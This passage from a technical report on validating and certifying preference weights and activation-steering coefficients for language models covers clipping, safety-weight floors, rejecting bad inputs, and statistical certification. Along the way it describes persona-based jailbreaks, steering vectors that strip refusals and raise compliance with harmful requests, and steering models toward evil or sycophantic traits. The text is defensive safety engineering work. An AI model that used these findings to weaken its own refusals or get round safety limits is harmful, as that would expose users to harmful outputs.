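A weight of exactly zero can also disable later corrections. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the user's weights while the model writes, giving more weight to objectives that the answer has neglected so far. It multiplies each initial weight by exp(−R/τ), where R is the objective's estimated reward so far, then divides each result by their total. A smaller τ allows larger adjustments. Suppose τ = 1 and the estimated rewards so far are 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. Initial weights of 0.7 for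 helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness become about 0.24 and 0.76, but initial weights of 1 and 0 don't change, because any multiple of zero is zero.

Leaving the input unchecked would be worse here. The same formula turns (2, −1) into about (−0.37, 1.37) because the total has become negative, and both preferences reverse partway through the answer. Luo and colleagues derive the formula only for positive initial weights, so software that uses it needs to enforce that condition somehow.

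### A floor on the safety weight

A minimum weight on safety prevents clipping from setting that weight to zero. With a floor of 0.3 on harmlessness, the permitted vectors run from (0.7, 0.3) to (0, 1), and the nearest one to (2, −1) is (0.7, 0.3). In the roofing example, this lowers the probability of the unsafe answer from 30% at (1, 0) to 21%. The developer with the sign bug also gets (0.7, 0.3), which is still far from the intended (0.2, 0.8) but much less harmful than (1, 0).

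A program that clips weights should apply the floor last and take the extra weight from the other objectives. If it instead raises the −1 in (2, −1) to a floor of 0.3 and then divides by the total, it gets about (0.87, 0.13), and the second weight is below the floor again.

With three objectives, when clipping raises one weight, the developer also has to decide how much to take from each of the others. Suppose the floor of 0.3 applies to the last entry of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Taking equal amounts from the other two gives (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Shrinking them in proportion gives about (0.47, 0.23, 0.3), which keeps the first weight twice as large as the second. Proportional shrinking seems closer to what the user asked for, but the documentation should specify which method the system uses.

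A floor also changes some valid inputs. A user who enters (0.9, 0.1) gets (0.7, 0.3), even though the original vector is in the simplex. If the system doesn't report the change, the user has the same problem as with any other silent clip.

The floor limits the weight, but its effect on behaviour depends on the model. At (0.7, 0.3), the roofing answer with safety advice ties with the full answer that has none, so a floor of 0.31 would favour the safer answer and a floor of 0.29 would favour the full one. In the battle-arena game that de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested, the weight on towers had almost no effect, so a floor on it would do little. Developers therefore have to choose the floor from measurements of the model's behaviour (the next section covers how to justify a permitted range).

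### Clipping inside the model

A system can also limit the activations themselves. Ordinary steering adds the same αv to every token's activation, even those that already show the desired behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares this with two methods that first measure the activation's projection, which is how far it extends along the steering direction. Both methods leave the activation alone if its projection is above a boundary. If the projection is below the boundary, one method moves it to a target value, and the other reflects it to the same distance above the boundary.

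Suppose the boundary is 4 and the target is 6. The three methods then change a token's projection as follows:

| Before | Add a fixed 4 | Move to target | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The fixed amount pushes the last token to 9, although it needed no correction.

The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. All three methods recovered much of the desired behaviour at their best settings. But adding a fixed amount lowered the scores on all three tests of general ability, and the scores collapsed at larger coefficients. This method also produced the most repeated text in long conversations, and small changes in the layer or coefficient sharply reduced its benefit.

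Reflection preserved general ability best, probably because it barely moves activations that are just below the boundary. Moving activations to a target did nearly as well, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, the activations for ordinary questions lay around or below the boundary, so the method altered text that had no problem.

These methods still require checking α. The target is the average projection of honest answers plus α times their standard deviation, so an extreme α sets an extreme target. A moderate target doesn't rule out side effects. The JSON vector that Xiong and colleagues tested also moved activations to a target, and it made Llama 2 answer harmful requests more often.

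Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a related method called activation capping in *The Assistant Axis*, a study with several authors from Anthropic. They asked open models to play 275 characters, such as a ghost, a bard and a consultant. They then subtracted the average activation for these characters from the average for the models' normal replies, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Models that drifted away from the assistant end of this axis were more likely to give harmful answers.

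The cap replaces an activation h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is now the lowest projection allowed. If v has length 1 and τ = 5, a projection of 3 gives a minimum of −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. A projection of 7 gives a minimum of 0, and nothing changes. Replacing "min" with "max" in the formula sets an upper limit instead.

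Lu and colleagues chose τ by measuring projections over 912,000 responses and trying four percentiles, of which the 25th best balanced safety and ability. They then tested the cap on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful request with an instruction to adopt a persona. Capping eight layers of Qwen3 32B or sixteen layers of Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of general ability. When one prompt told Qwen to act as a broker of insider-trading information, the capped model still took the role but refused the requests or suggested legal alternatives.

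They appear to have chosen the layers and threshold on the same tests, so the 60% may be somewhat too high. The models were also much less capable than frontier models, and none used step-by-step reasoning.

Such a cap could also indirectly limit a user's steering coefficient. If someone pushed the model away from the assistant end with α = −50, the cap would restore the projection at the capped layers, whatever the length of the steering vector. But it wouldn't limit movement in other directions, and Lu and colleagues didn't test it for this purpose.

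A threshold calibrated on one kind of text may not suit another. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured the usual state of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. That state was above the English thresholds only in English. A cap calibrated on English would therefore alter the model's normal state in the other 30 languages, generally most in those with the least text on the web.

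Yoo and colleagues calculated this from projections and didn't run the cap, so its effect on answers is unknown. The cap could improve safety, since the share of clearly harmful answers across nine languages fell from 51% to 23% when they steered the model towards the assistant end during a persona-based jailbreak. But a limit that rarely affects normal English answers would routinely change normal Swahili ones, and a developer who tested only English wouldn't notice.

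Google's 2022 image generator Imagen is an earlier example of clipping inside a model. It combined a prediction that used the prompt with one that ignored it, in proportions g and 1 − g. A guidance weight g above one extrapolates, as decoding-time realignment does with λ. High values of g made the images match the prompt more closely, but they also pushed pixel values outside the training images' range of −1 to 1, and the images became oversaturated.

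Clipping pixel values at 1 makes pixels of 1 and 2 identical. Imagen produced better pictures with a method that finds a high percentile of the pixel magnitudes in each image. If that percentile value is above 1, the method clips pixels at that value and then divides the whole image by it. If the value is 2, for example, pixels of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which preserves the contrast between them.

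### The case for rejecting

Internet engineers have argued for decades about how software should treat bad input. Under an old rule called the robustness principle, software should "be strict when sending and tolerant when receiving." Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, a document from the Internet Architecture Board, argue that tolerating unexpected input is no longer always the best practice. When software silently accepts a fault, nobody has a reason to fix it. Other programs come to depend on the fault, and eventually everyone has to support it.

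They give an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Its rules let a program list optional features in any order, but some widely used servers broke the connection if the last item was empty. Makers of other software had to learn about the bug and order their lists to avoid it.

Silently rescaling preference weights could cause problems later. If a service divides (70, 30) by its total, some customers will write programs that send percentages. Suppose the developers later add a reasonable feature that lets the total set the reward's strength relative to the KL penalty. Those programs would then run with an effective penalty a hundredth as strong as before. If the service had rejected percentages from the start, each customer could have fixed their program in a few minutes.

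Thomson and Schinazi recommend explicit error messages that help the sender find the fault. For the developer with the sign bug, a useful message would include the weight's name, the value received (−0.8) and the permitted range. Rejection also makes later audits easier, because every answer in the log was produced with the weights the caller sent.

A program that rejects a weight if it is below 0 or above 1 will accept "not a number" (NaN), because both comparisons are false. It should accept a weight only if it is at least 0 and at most 1. If the weights must add up to 1, the program also needs a small tolerance for rounding, since three equal weights written as 0.33 add up to 0.99. Correcting that total is harmless if the documentation mentions it.

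### What rejection costs

Rejecting an input makes the call fail, sometimes for people who did nothing wrong. *Claude newer models throw error when using `temperature` and `top_p`*, a bug report by lbesenyei for the website software Drupal, describes prompts that failed even though the user had set no sampling values. Presumably the software had filled them in. The proposed fix was to leave out one of the parameters when calling Claude models.

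Omitting a parameter like this is usually harmless when it only affects how varied the text is, but it is riskier with a safety weight. Suppose an education company sends (0.4, 0.6), and a software update turns this into (0.4, −0.6). The service rejects the call, and the company's error handling tries again without any weights. If the default is (0.9, 0.1), the pupils get a less cautious system than if the service had clipped the safety weight to a floor of 0.3. The service can avoid this by choosing a cautious default or by requiring the weights in every call.

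Rejection can also be out of proportion to the fault. Thomson and Schinazi give the example of BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other which routes are available. Its rules once required a router to reset the whole connection after a single invalid message. Many operators ignored this and dropped only the affected route, and the official rules later changed to include more measured responses. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to reject one request without ending the conversation.

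Their advice also assumes that someone can fix the faulty sender. A robot whose software nobody updates will keep sending the same bad number, and stopping it mid-motion may be dangerous. Its designers should define a fallback in advance, such as the last valid weights, and have the robot report each use of it.

Clipping suits some coefficients that software adjusts automatically, as in Bo and colleagues' chatbot, which responds to complaints. If the coefficient reaches 12 and the tested limit is 10, using 10 makes more sense than giving the user no answer.

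The program must then store the clipped value, though. Suppose each correction changes the coefficient by 5, and the stored coefficient climbs to 40 because the program clips it to 10 only when steering. A user who changes their mind would see no change until the seventh complaint, because the first six would only bring the stored coefficient back down to 10.

### What deployed interfaces do

The closest settings in widely used interfaces control how the system chooses each token. Temperature controls randomness, while top_p and top_k limit the choice to the most likely tokens, top_p by total probability and top_k by number. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists a range of 0 to 2 for temperature and −100 to 100 for logit bias, which the system adds to the raw score of a token the user specifies.

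Logit bias is also the setting most like a steering coefficient, because adding b to a token's score multiplies its probability by exp(b) before normalisation. OpenAI says that values between −1 and 1 should make a token somewhat more or less likely, while −100 should ban it and 100 should force the model to choose it. The interface therefore accepts values that ruin the text, so its permitted range is not a validated range.

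Ranges also differ between companies. Anthropic's 2025 documentation gave a temperature range of 0 to 1 for Claude, and AWS's *Request and Response* gives the same range for Claude on Amazon's service. A program that uses 1.2 with an OpenAI model is out of range if its owner switches to one of these Claude models. Clipping gives 1, while rescaling from OpenAI's range of 0 to 2 gives 0.6. If both companies define temperature in the usual way, 1 is the closer match, but software that receives only the number 1.2 can't determine what the caller wanted.

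Anthropic has since moved towards rejection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returns an error if a caller sets both temperature and top_p, according to Anthropic's migration guide. For Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic reports that any non-default value for temperature, top_p or top_k returns a 400 (bad request) error.

The same number can have a different result when the request goes through another company. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface, ignores these three settings for Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same treatment for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.

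| Model and interface | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Non-default temperature | Error |
| Opus 4.7, OpenRouter | Non-default temperature | Call succeeds, value has no effect |
| Sonnet 5, OpenRouter | Non-default temperature | Call succeeds, value has no effect |

OpenRouter's choice is understandable, because its customers often switch between models and don't want their programs to break. It also documents the behaviour. But a developer who hasn't read the guide could set a temperature of 0.2 for consistent answers, get the default randomness, and blame the model. Ignoring a safety weight could have much worse consequences.

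Some inputs are acceptable separately but not together. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, developers can turn off Claude Opus 5's reasoning and choose its effort level, but they get an error if they turn reasoning off at either of the two highest levels. Steering needs similar rules, because a coefficient that works at four layers may make the text incoherent at sixteen, even if both numbers are within their separate limits.

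Steering tools such as Goodfire's Auto Steer and the slider by Bo and colleagues avoid out-of-range requests by limiting what users can enter, but a server still has to check any number a developer sends directly.

### Accepting with a warning

Researchers sometimes need values that a public service should refuse. Reichherzer and colleagues used a weight of −4.5 to expose a rare security fault, and clipping it to zero would have hidden the fault. A service for researchers can reasonably accept such values with a warning.

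A system can also accept a setting and warn the caller about its possible effect. For example, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default sampling values, but the text might then lack the watermark that Anthropic uses to mark its models' output.

A warning returned with the answer is weak protection, because most programs will read the answer and ignore the warning. It is safer to reject an out-of-range value unless the caller has added an explicit instruction to allow it. A bug that flips a value's sign won't also add that instruction. The service should also limit this option to approved research accounts. Otherwise, a customer who gets an error may copy the instruction from an online forum into a public product.

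The response should include both the requested weights and the weights the system used, so that a researcher can confirm that no other software changed them. Even in research, the system should return an error for some inputs, such as "not a number", or weights that don't sum to one when the method's formula requires it. Running these inputs would reveal little about the model, because the arithmetic would be wrong.

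## Can a range of inputs be certified as safe?

A developer can certify that a particular failure is rare at particular settings, for prompts like those in the test. This is useful, but much narrower than certifying that a range of inputs is safe. Some mathematical bounds cover every weight vector, including negative ones, but they apply to idealised systems and don't directly limit harm.

### What a certificate has to name

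A complete certificate might read, "At α = 0, 1 and 2, the model complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests of the kind in this test set, with 95% confidence." It specifies a property (complying with fewer than 1%), a range of inputs (three values of α), a distribution of prompts (the kind in the test set) and a confidence level. A 95% confidence level means the procedure would issue a false certificate at most 5% of the time. For steering, the certificate should also specify the model, the vector and the layers.

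Whether a range of steering coefficients appears safe depends on the prompts used to test it, which are easy to overlook. Steering that barely affects a model's answers to direct requests can still make attacks much more successful, so a certificate based on direct requests gives little assurance about attacks.

A mathematical proof can cover every prompt, and then it needs neither a distribution nor a confidence level.

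### A bound for the ideal policy

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a simple bound. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let P be the sum of the positive weights and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights, so P + N = Σ|w|. The weighted score w·r(y) then lies between −N and P.

The best policy is π_w(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(w·r(y)/β)/Z. Here Z is the average of exp(w·r/β) over the reference policy's responses, so log Z lies between −N/β and P/β. Since log π_w(y) − log π_ref(y) = w·r(y)/β − log Z, and both terms on the right lie in that interval, their difference can't exceed its length:

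|log π_w(y) − log π_ref(y)| ≤ Σ|w|/β.

With β = 1, no response's probability can change by more than a factor of 2.7 for weights in the preference simplex, 20 for weights of (2, −1), or about 8,100 for (5, −4). The same limits apply to changes in the odds of any group of responses, such as all the harmful ones. If the reference policy gives a harmful response once in 100,000 attempts, the best policy for (2, −1) does so at most about once in 5,000.

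In the roofing example, harmlessness ran from −1 to 1, so its weight counts double and the limit at (2, −1) is 2 + 2 = 4. Under that limit, the unsafe answer's probability could be as high as 95%, and it was actually 63%.

An operator could therefore limit Σ|w| instead of banning negative weights. That limit would also catch (70, 30), whose entries add up to 100. But it is only useful if β is large enough. With β = 0.1, the value in one of Liu and colleagues' summarising experiments, the bound at (2, −1) still permits a change by a factor of about ten trillion. The bound also covers only changes from the reference policy, so it gives little protection if that policy already complies with harmful requests.

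Trained networks may not satisfy the bound, because it describes the exact optimum. A preference-conditioned policy approximates that optimum only for weights like those in training. Multi-objective decoding follows the formula more closely. If each component model's log-probabilities are within L of the ideal, the earlier error limit raises the bound to Σ|w| × (1/β + 2L), but L is the largest error over all possible responses, which nobody can measure. Activation steering has no reward or β, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

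### Distance from the trained weights

Another bound applies to agents that store several trained policies and choose among their actions, as GPI-PD does. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) write the reward at each step as φ·w, where φ is a list of features, one for each objective. For each stored policy, the agent learns successor features ψ, the expected future total of each feature. In this total, features t steps away are multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below one. The value of a policy for any weights w is then ψ·w, and the agent takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy.

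Suppose each stored policy is the best one for its own weights. Barreto and colleagues prove that, compared with the best policy for w, the agent loses at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε).

Here d is the distance from w to the nearest trained weight vector, φ_max is the greatest possible length of φ, and ε is the largest error in the predicted values.

For example, let γ = 0.9 and φ_max = 1, with no prediction error, so the bound is 20d. The agent has policies for (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Each step's reward lies between −‖w‖ and ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so no two policies can differ in value by more than 20‖w‖:

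| Weights | Distance d | Bound on the loss | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.35 | 7.1 | 15.8 |
| (1.1, −0.1) | 0.14 | 2.8 | 22.1 |
| (2, −1) | 1.41 | 28.3 | 44.7 |
| (5, −4) | 5.66 | 113.1 | 128.1 |

The bound is tighter at (1.1, −0.1), just outside the simplex, than at (0.75, 0.25), which is inside it but halfway between two trained vectors. The bound is weak at (2, −1) and rules out very little at (5, −4).

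We can lower the bound for (2, −1) from 28 to 20. There is no KL penalty here, so the best policy for (1, 0) is also the best for (2, 0), which is only 1 away from (2, −1). The remaining distance comes entirely from the −1 weight on harmlessness.

Barreto and colleagues suggest covering the whole permitted range with trained vectors, so that every w is close to one of them. To keep the loss below 1 in this example, every w must be within 0.05 of a trained vector. This takes 15 vectors for the simplex and 43 for the line from (2, −1) to (−1, 2). The extra policies would include some trained to seek harm.

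The bound also measures loss using the requested weights, so a small loss at (2, −1) is not evidence of safety. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) avoids this problem by treating safety as a constraint separate from the reward.

Larger weights also amplify prediction errors, as *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (2023) points out. If ψ is off by a vector of length 0.1, the predicted value can be off by up to 0.1 × ‖w‖. Multiplied by 20, this error adds 2 to the bound at w = (1, 0) and about 13 at w = (5, −4).

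### Limits on what a network predicts

Storing one policy per weight vector becomes impractical with many objectives, so some researchers train a single network to predict ψ for any weights. Kim, Park and Kim (2022) warn in *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that such a network can make large errors when the weights have the opposite sign from those in training. For example, a network trained to approach goals may generalise badly to avoiding them.

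To fix this, they calculate upper and lower bounds on the best achievable value and limit the network's predictions to that interval. The lower bound is the highest value that any policy already learned achieves under the new weights. For the upper bound, they write the new weights as a combination of trained weights, in which some coefficients may be negative. An objective with a positive coefficient contributes at most its best achievable total, and one with a negative coefficient contributes at most its worst possible total with the sign reversed.

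Suppose the weights are (2, −1), the best achievable total for helpfulness is 8, and the lowest possible total for harmlessness is −10. The upper limit is 2 × 8 + 10 = 26. If the policy trained for helpfulness earns 8 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, its value is 2 × 8 − 1 = 15, which is the lower limit. If the network predicts 40, the method uses 26 instead.

They tested this in a grid world where an agent collects objects from two or four classes. In each training task, one class was worth 1 and the others 0. In the test tasks, every class was worth either 1 or −1, so all but one of these tasks had a negative weight. The network did poorly in this rare direct test of a weight-conditioned network outside the simplex. With two classes, the upper limit changed 43% of the network's highest predicted values and the lower limit changed 24%. The limits changed the agent's action about 22%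 of the time and clearly improved its scores.

The resulting agent is better but not certified. The theorem includes the prediction errors for the trained tasks, which Kim, Park and Kim leave out in practice because they expect them to be small. The upper limit is also loose when the lowest possible reward is very low.

Negative weights don't always cause problems in this setting. In one of Barreto and colleagues' tests, the value of each class of object varied between −1 and 1 across 250 tasks, and the agent's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies. Unlike the network in the grid world, that agent had learned from tasks with negative weights.

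### Counting failures

Statistical certification doesn't require a theory of the model. A developer draws prompts at random from the chosen distribution, runs the system at one setting, and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 1% and 300 trials, that chance is just under 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. With three failures, the upper limit rises to about 2.6%.

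Testing more settings raises the chance that at least one unsafe setting passes by luck. With eleven settings and a 5% risk of error for each, that chance could be as high as 55%. The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the eleven tests. If no failures then occur in 300 trials at each setting, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that all eleven failure rates are below about 1.8%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 537 trials per setting without a failure, or 5,907 in total.

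Five controls with eleven values each give 11⁵ = 161,051 combinations. After the same correction, showing a rate below 1% for all of them would take 1,492 trials per combination, or about 240 million answers. The total is this large mainly because there are so many combinations, since the correction multiplies the trials for each one by only about five.

Drawing a random combination for each trial takes less testing, but 300 trials without a failure would put an upper limit only on the average failure rate over all combinations. A few combinations could still fail every time, and a user could choose one of them.

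Even a valid certificate has gaps:

- It covers only the values tested, not those in between.
- Attackers choose their prompts deliberately, so a failure rate for random prompts doesn't limit how often they succeed.
- The judge may miss failures. If it detects only 70% of them, no observed failures in 300 trials limits the true rate to about 1.4%, not 1%.
- A rate of 1% may be too high. A service that receives a million such requests a day could still fail 10,000 times. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

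Researchers can estimate much lower fault rates from fewer trials by amplifying a rare fault, as Reichherzer and colleagues did. But those estimates rely on extending a trend, so they don't have the same guarantee.

### Letting the data choose the coefficient

A developer may prefer to fix an acceptable failure rate and find the largest coefficient that meets it. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced one method for this. It requires a calibration set of n prompts and a loss between 0 and 1 for each prompt at each setting. If the outcome is either pass or fail, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

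The developer adds one imaginary failure to the count at each setting, then divides by n + 1. The method selects the least cautious setting for which the result doesn't exceed the target. Suppose the target is 2%, there are 299 prompts, and a larger α is riskier:

| α | Failures | (Failures + 1)/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 5 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 12 | 4.3% |

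The method selects α = 3. It guarantees that the expected loss on the next prompt is at most 2% if that prompt comes from the same source as the calibration prompts. (The exact condition is exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the prompts are equally likely.) *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this expectation also averages over possible calibration sets. An unlucky set could therefore produce a coefficient with a failure rate above 2%, and the guarantee doesn't specify how often this happens.

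The theorem also requires that the loss on every prompt, not just the average loss, never falls as α rises and the setting becomes riskier. To see why, suppose the developer also knew the next prompt's loss at every setting and used all 300 real losses to choose the largest α that met the target. The average loss at that α would be at most 2%, and so would the next prompt's expected loss, because the next prompt is equally likely to be any of the 300. The actual method counts the next prompt as a failure, so it never selects a larger α than this. If the loss never falls as α rises, a smaller α can't be worse and the guarantee follows, but if the loss can fall, the smaller α may be more harmful.

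*Conformal Risk Control* includes an example of how badly this can go wrong, in which the losses at different settings are independent coin flips. Suppose each of 1,000 settings fails on a random 10% of prompts. With 50 calibration prompts, any one setting has a 0.5% chance of showing no failures, but there is over a 99% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will show none. A setting with no failures in calibration appears to meet a 2% target but still fails on 10% of prompts.

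Steering doesn't reliably meet the condition. Cao and colleagues found fewer coherent harmful answers at α = 5 than at α = 2.5, because the text had become incoherent. Someone choosing the largest coefficient based only on a low number of harmful answers would therefore pick 5.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two ways to handle failure rates that don't consistently rise with α. The first counts a prompt as a failure at α if it fails at α or at any smaller, more cautious value. This keeps the guarantee for a finite number of prompts, but it can be very strict, because a prompt that fails only at α = 1 also counts as a failure at every larger value. The second averages over prompts first, then uses the highest average failure rate at α or any smaller value. It is less strict, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set.

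*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a guarantee that covers several controls at once and doesn't need the loss to rise steadily. The guarantee depends on how stable the selection procedure is, and it is weaker if adding one prompt could switch the choice to a coefficient with very different losses.

### Learn then Test

Learn then Test tests each setting separately, so it works even if the failure rate rises and falls across settings in any pattern. As *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes it, the method tests the hypothesis that a setting's risk is above the target, and accepts the setting only if it can reject that hypothesis. It corrects for the number of tests to keep the chance of accepting even one bad setting below a chosen limit, such as 5%. The calculation above for eleven settings is a simple case of this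 method.

A developer who fixes the order of the tests in advance doesn't have to divide the 5% among the settings. The developer starts with the setting most likely to be safe, tests each one at the full 5% level, and stops at the first that doesn't pass. A bad setting can be accepted only if the first bad setting in the order passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. If all eleven settings show no failures in 300 trials each, the upper limit on each setting's failure rate is about 1%, instead of 1.8%.

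The drawback is that the procedure stops at the first failed test, even if later settings are safe. If risk rises steadily with α, testing upward from zero misses few safe settings. Otherwise, the guarantee still holds, but the developer may certify fewer settings than the data could support.

Another reason to use Learn then Test is that several controls together have no single scale from cautious to risky. *CARE* (2026), a method for checking medical summaries, uses conformal risk control for hallucinations because it has only one threshold to set. It has two thresholds for omissions, so it uses Learn then Test with a fixed testing order.

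The choice between the methods also depends on the kind of guarantee required. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that guarantees about expected loss typically allow tighter control than guarantees that hold with high probability. It calibrates a number that directly controls an agent's policy, which is similar to choosing a weight or coefficient. For a public interface, a high-probability guarantee seems more suitable because the operator calibrates once and every user depends on the result.

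### Guarantees for steered models

Nobody appears to have published a statistical guarantee that an activation-steered model's rate of harmful answers stays below a stated limit, though several recent methods guarantee or control something related.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses conformal risk control for a system that intervenes while a model generates text. The system is calibrated on safe prompts with safe answers, which limits how often it intervenes unnecessarily. This protects usefulness, but the system could meet this limit and still let harmful answers through.

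*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens steering on prompts unlike the examples used to build the steering vector. Its method scores how unusual each prompt is and ranks that score against a reference set. Steering strength stays normal up to a chosen percentile, then falls linearly to zero at the 100th. If the chosen percentile is 90, a prompt at the 95th gets half the normal strength. This keeps steering close to the conditions the developer has examined, but it doesn't establish a failure rate under those conditions.

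Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Cheng and colleagues that is guaranteed to move activations into a prescribed region. Guaranteeing safe behaviour would also require evidence that activations in that region produce safe text. A reason for doubt is that Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors, which detected a concept well but suppressed it when added to the activations.

### Procedures for choosing α

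Two procedures from 2026 offer a more systematic way to choose a coefficient, but both check the text's quality, not its safety.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the current choice of α "largely heuristic" and propose a two-step search. The developer first finds the largest coefficient at which the output hasn't clearly degenerated into, for example, concentrating on a few tokens or ignoring the prompt. The developer then picks the coefficient between zero and that value at which the output expresses the concept most strongly while cross-entropy rises by less than a set limit.

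A steered model could easily stay within the budget and still lose its refusals. Suppose the test text contains one refusal in every 100,000 tokens, and steering raises the cross-entropy at the refusal's first word from 0.02 to 5. The model has almost stopped refusing, but the average rises by only 0.00005. The concern is realistic, because when Xiong and colleagues tested a compliance vector on Llama 3, the model gave far more harmful answers at a coefficient that left its ordinary answers about as good as before.

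*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses the other procedure to compare steering methods at equal levels of coherence. It searches between α = 0 and α = 10 by repeatedly halving the interval. If the average coherence at the midpoint is above the target, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. About ten steps narrow the interval to 0.01. The search assumes coherence falls steadily as α rises. A high average can also include broken answers, since 80 out of 100 could mean four answers in five are perfect and the fifth is nonsense.

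Their judge is instructed to ignore everything except coherence. A completely wrong answer can still score 100, and their example is something a mean person might say. This suits their purpose, because they were deliberately steering models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. At a coherence of 80, their strongest method averaged between 96.8 and 99.2 out of 100 for these traits in three models, compared with 46.1 to 74.8 for ordinary difference-of-means steering. So a coefficient can meet the coherence target while the model shows an unwanted trait almost as strongly as the scale allows.

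Either search can still supply a value of α to test for safety. The developer chooses α on one set of prompts, then runs the model at that value on 300 new harmful requests, including attacks. If the model complies with none, the failure rate for requests of that kind is below about 1% with 95% confidence, with no correction needed because only one setting was tested. If it complies with some, lowering α and trying again counts as a second test, which the developer has to allow for in advance. The resulting certificate covers only the tested coefficient, so an interface that relies on it should offer that value and not a slider from zero up to it, because a smaller coefficient isn't necessarily safer.
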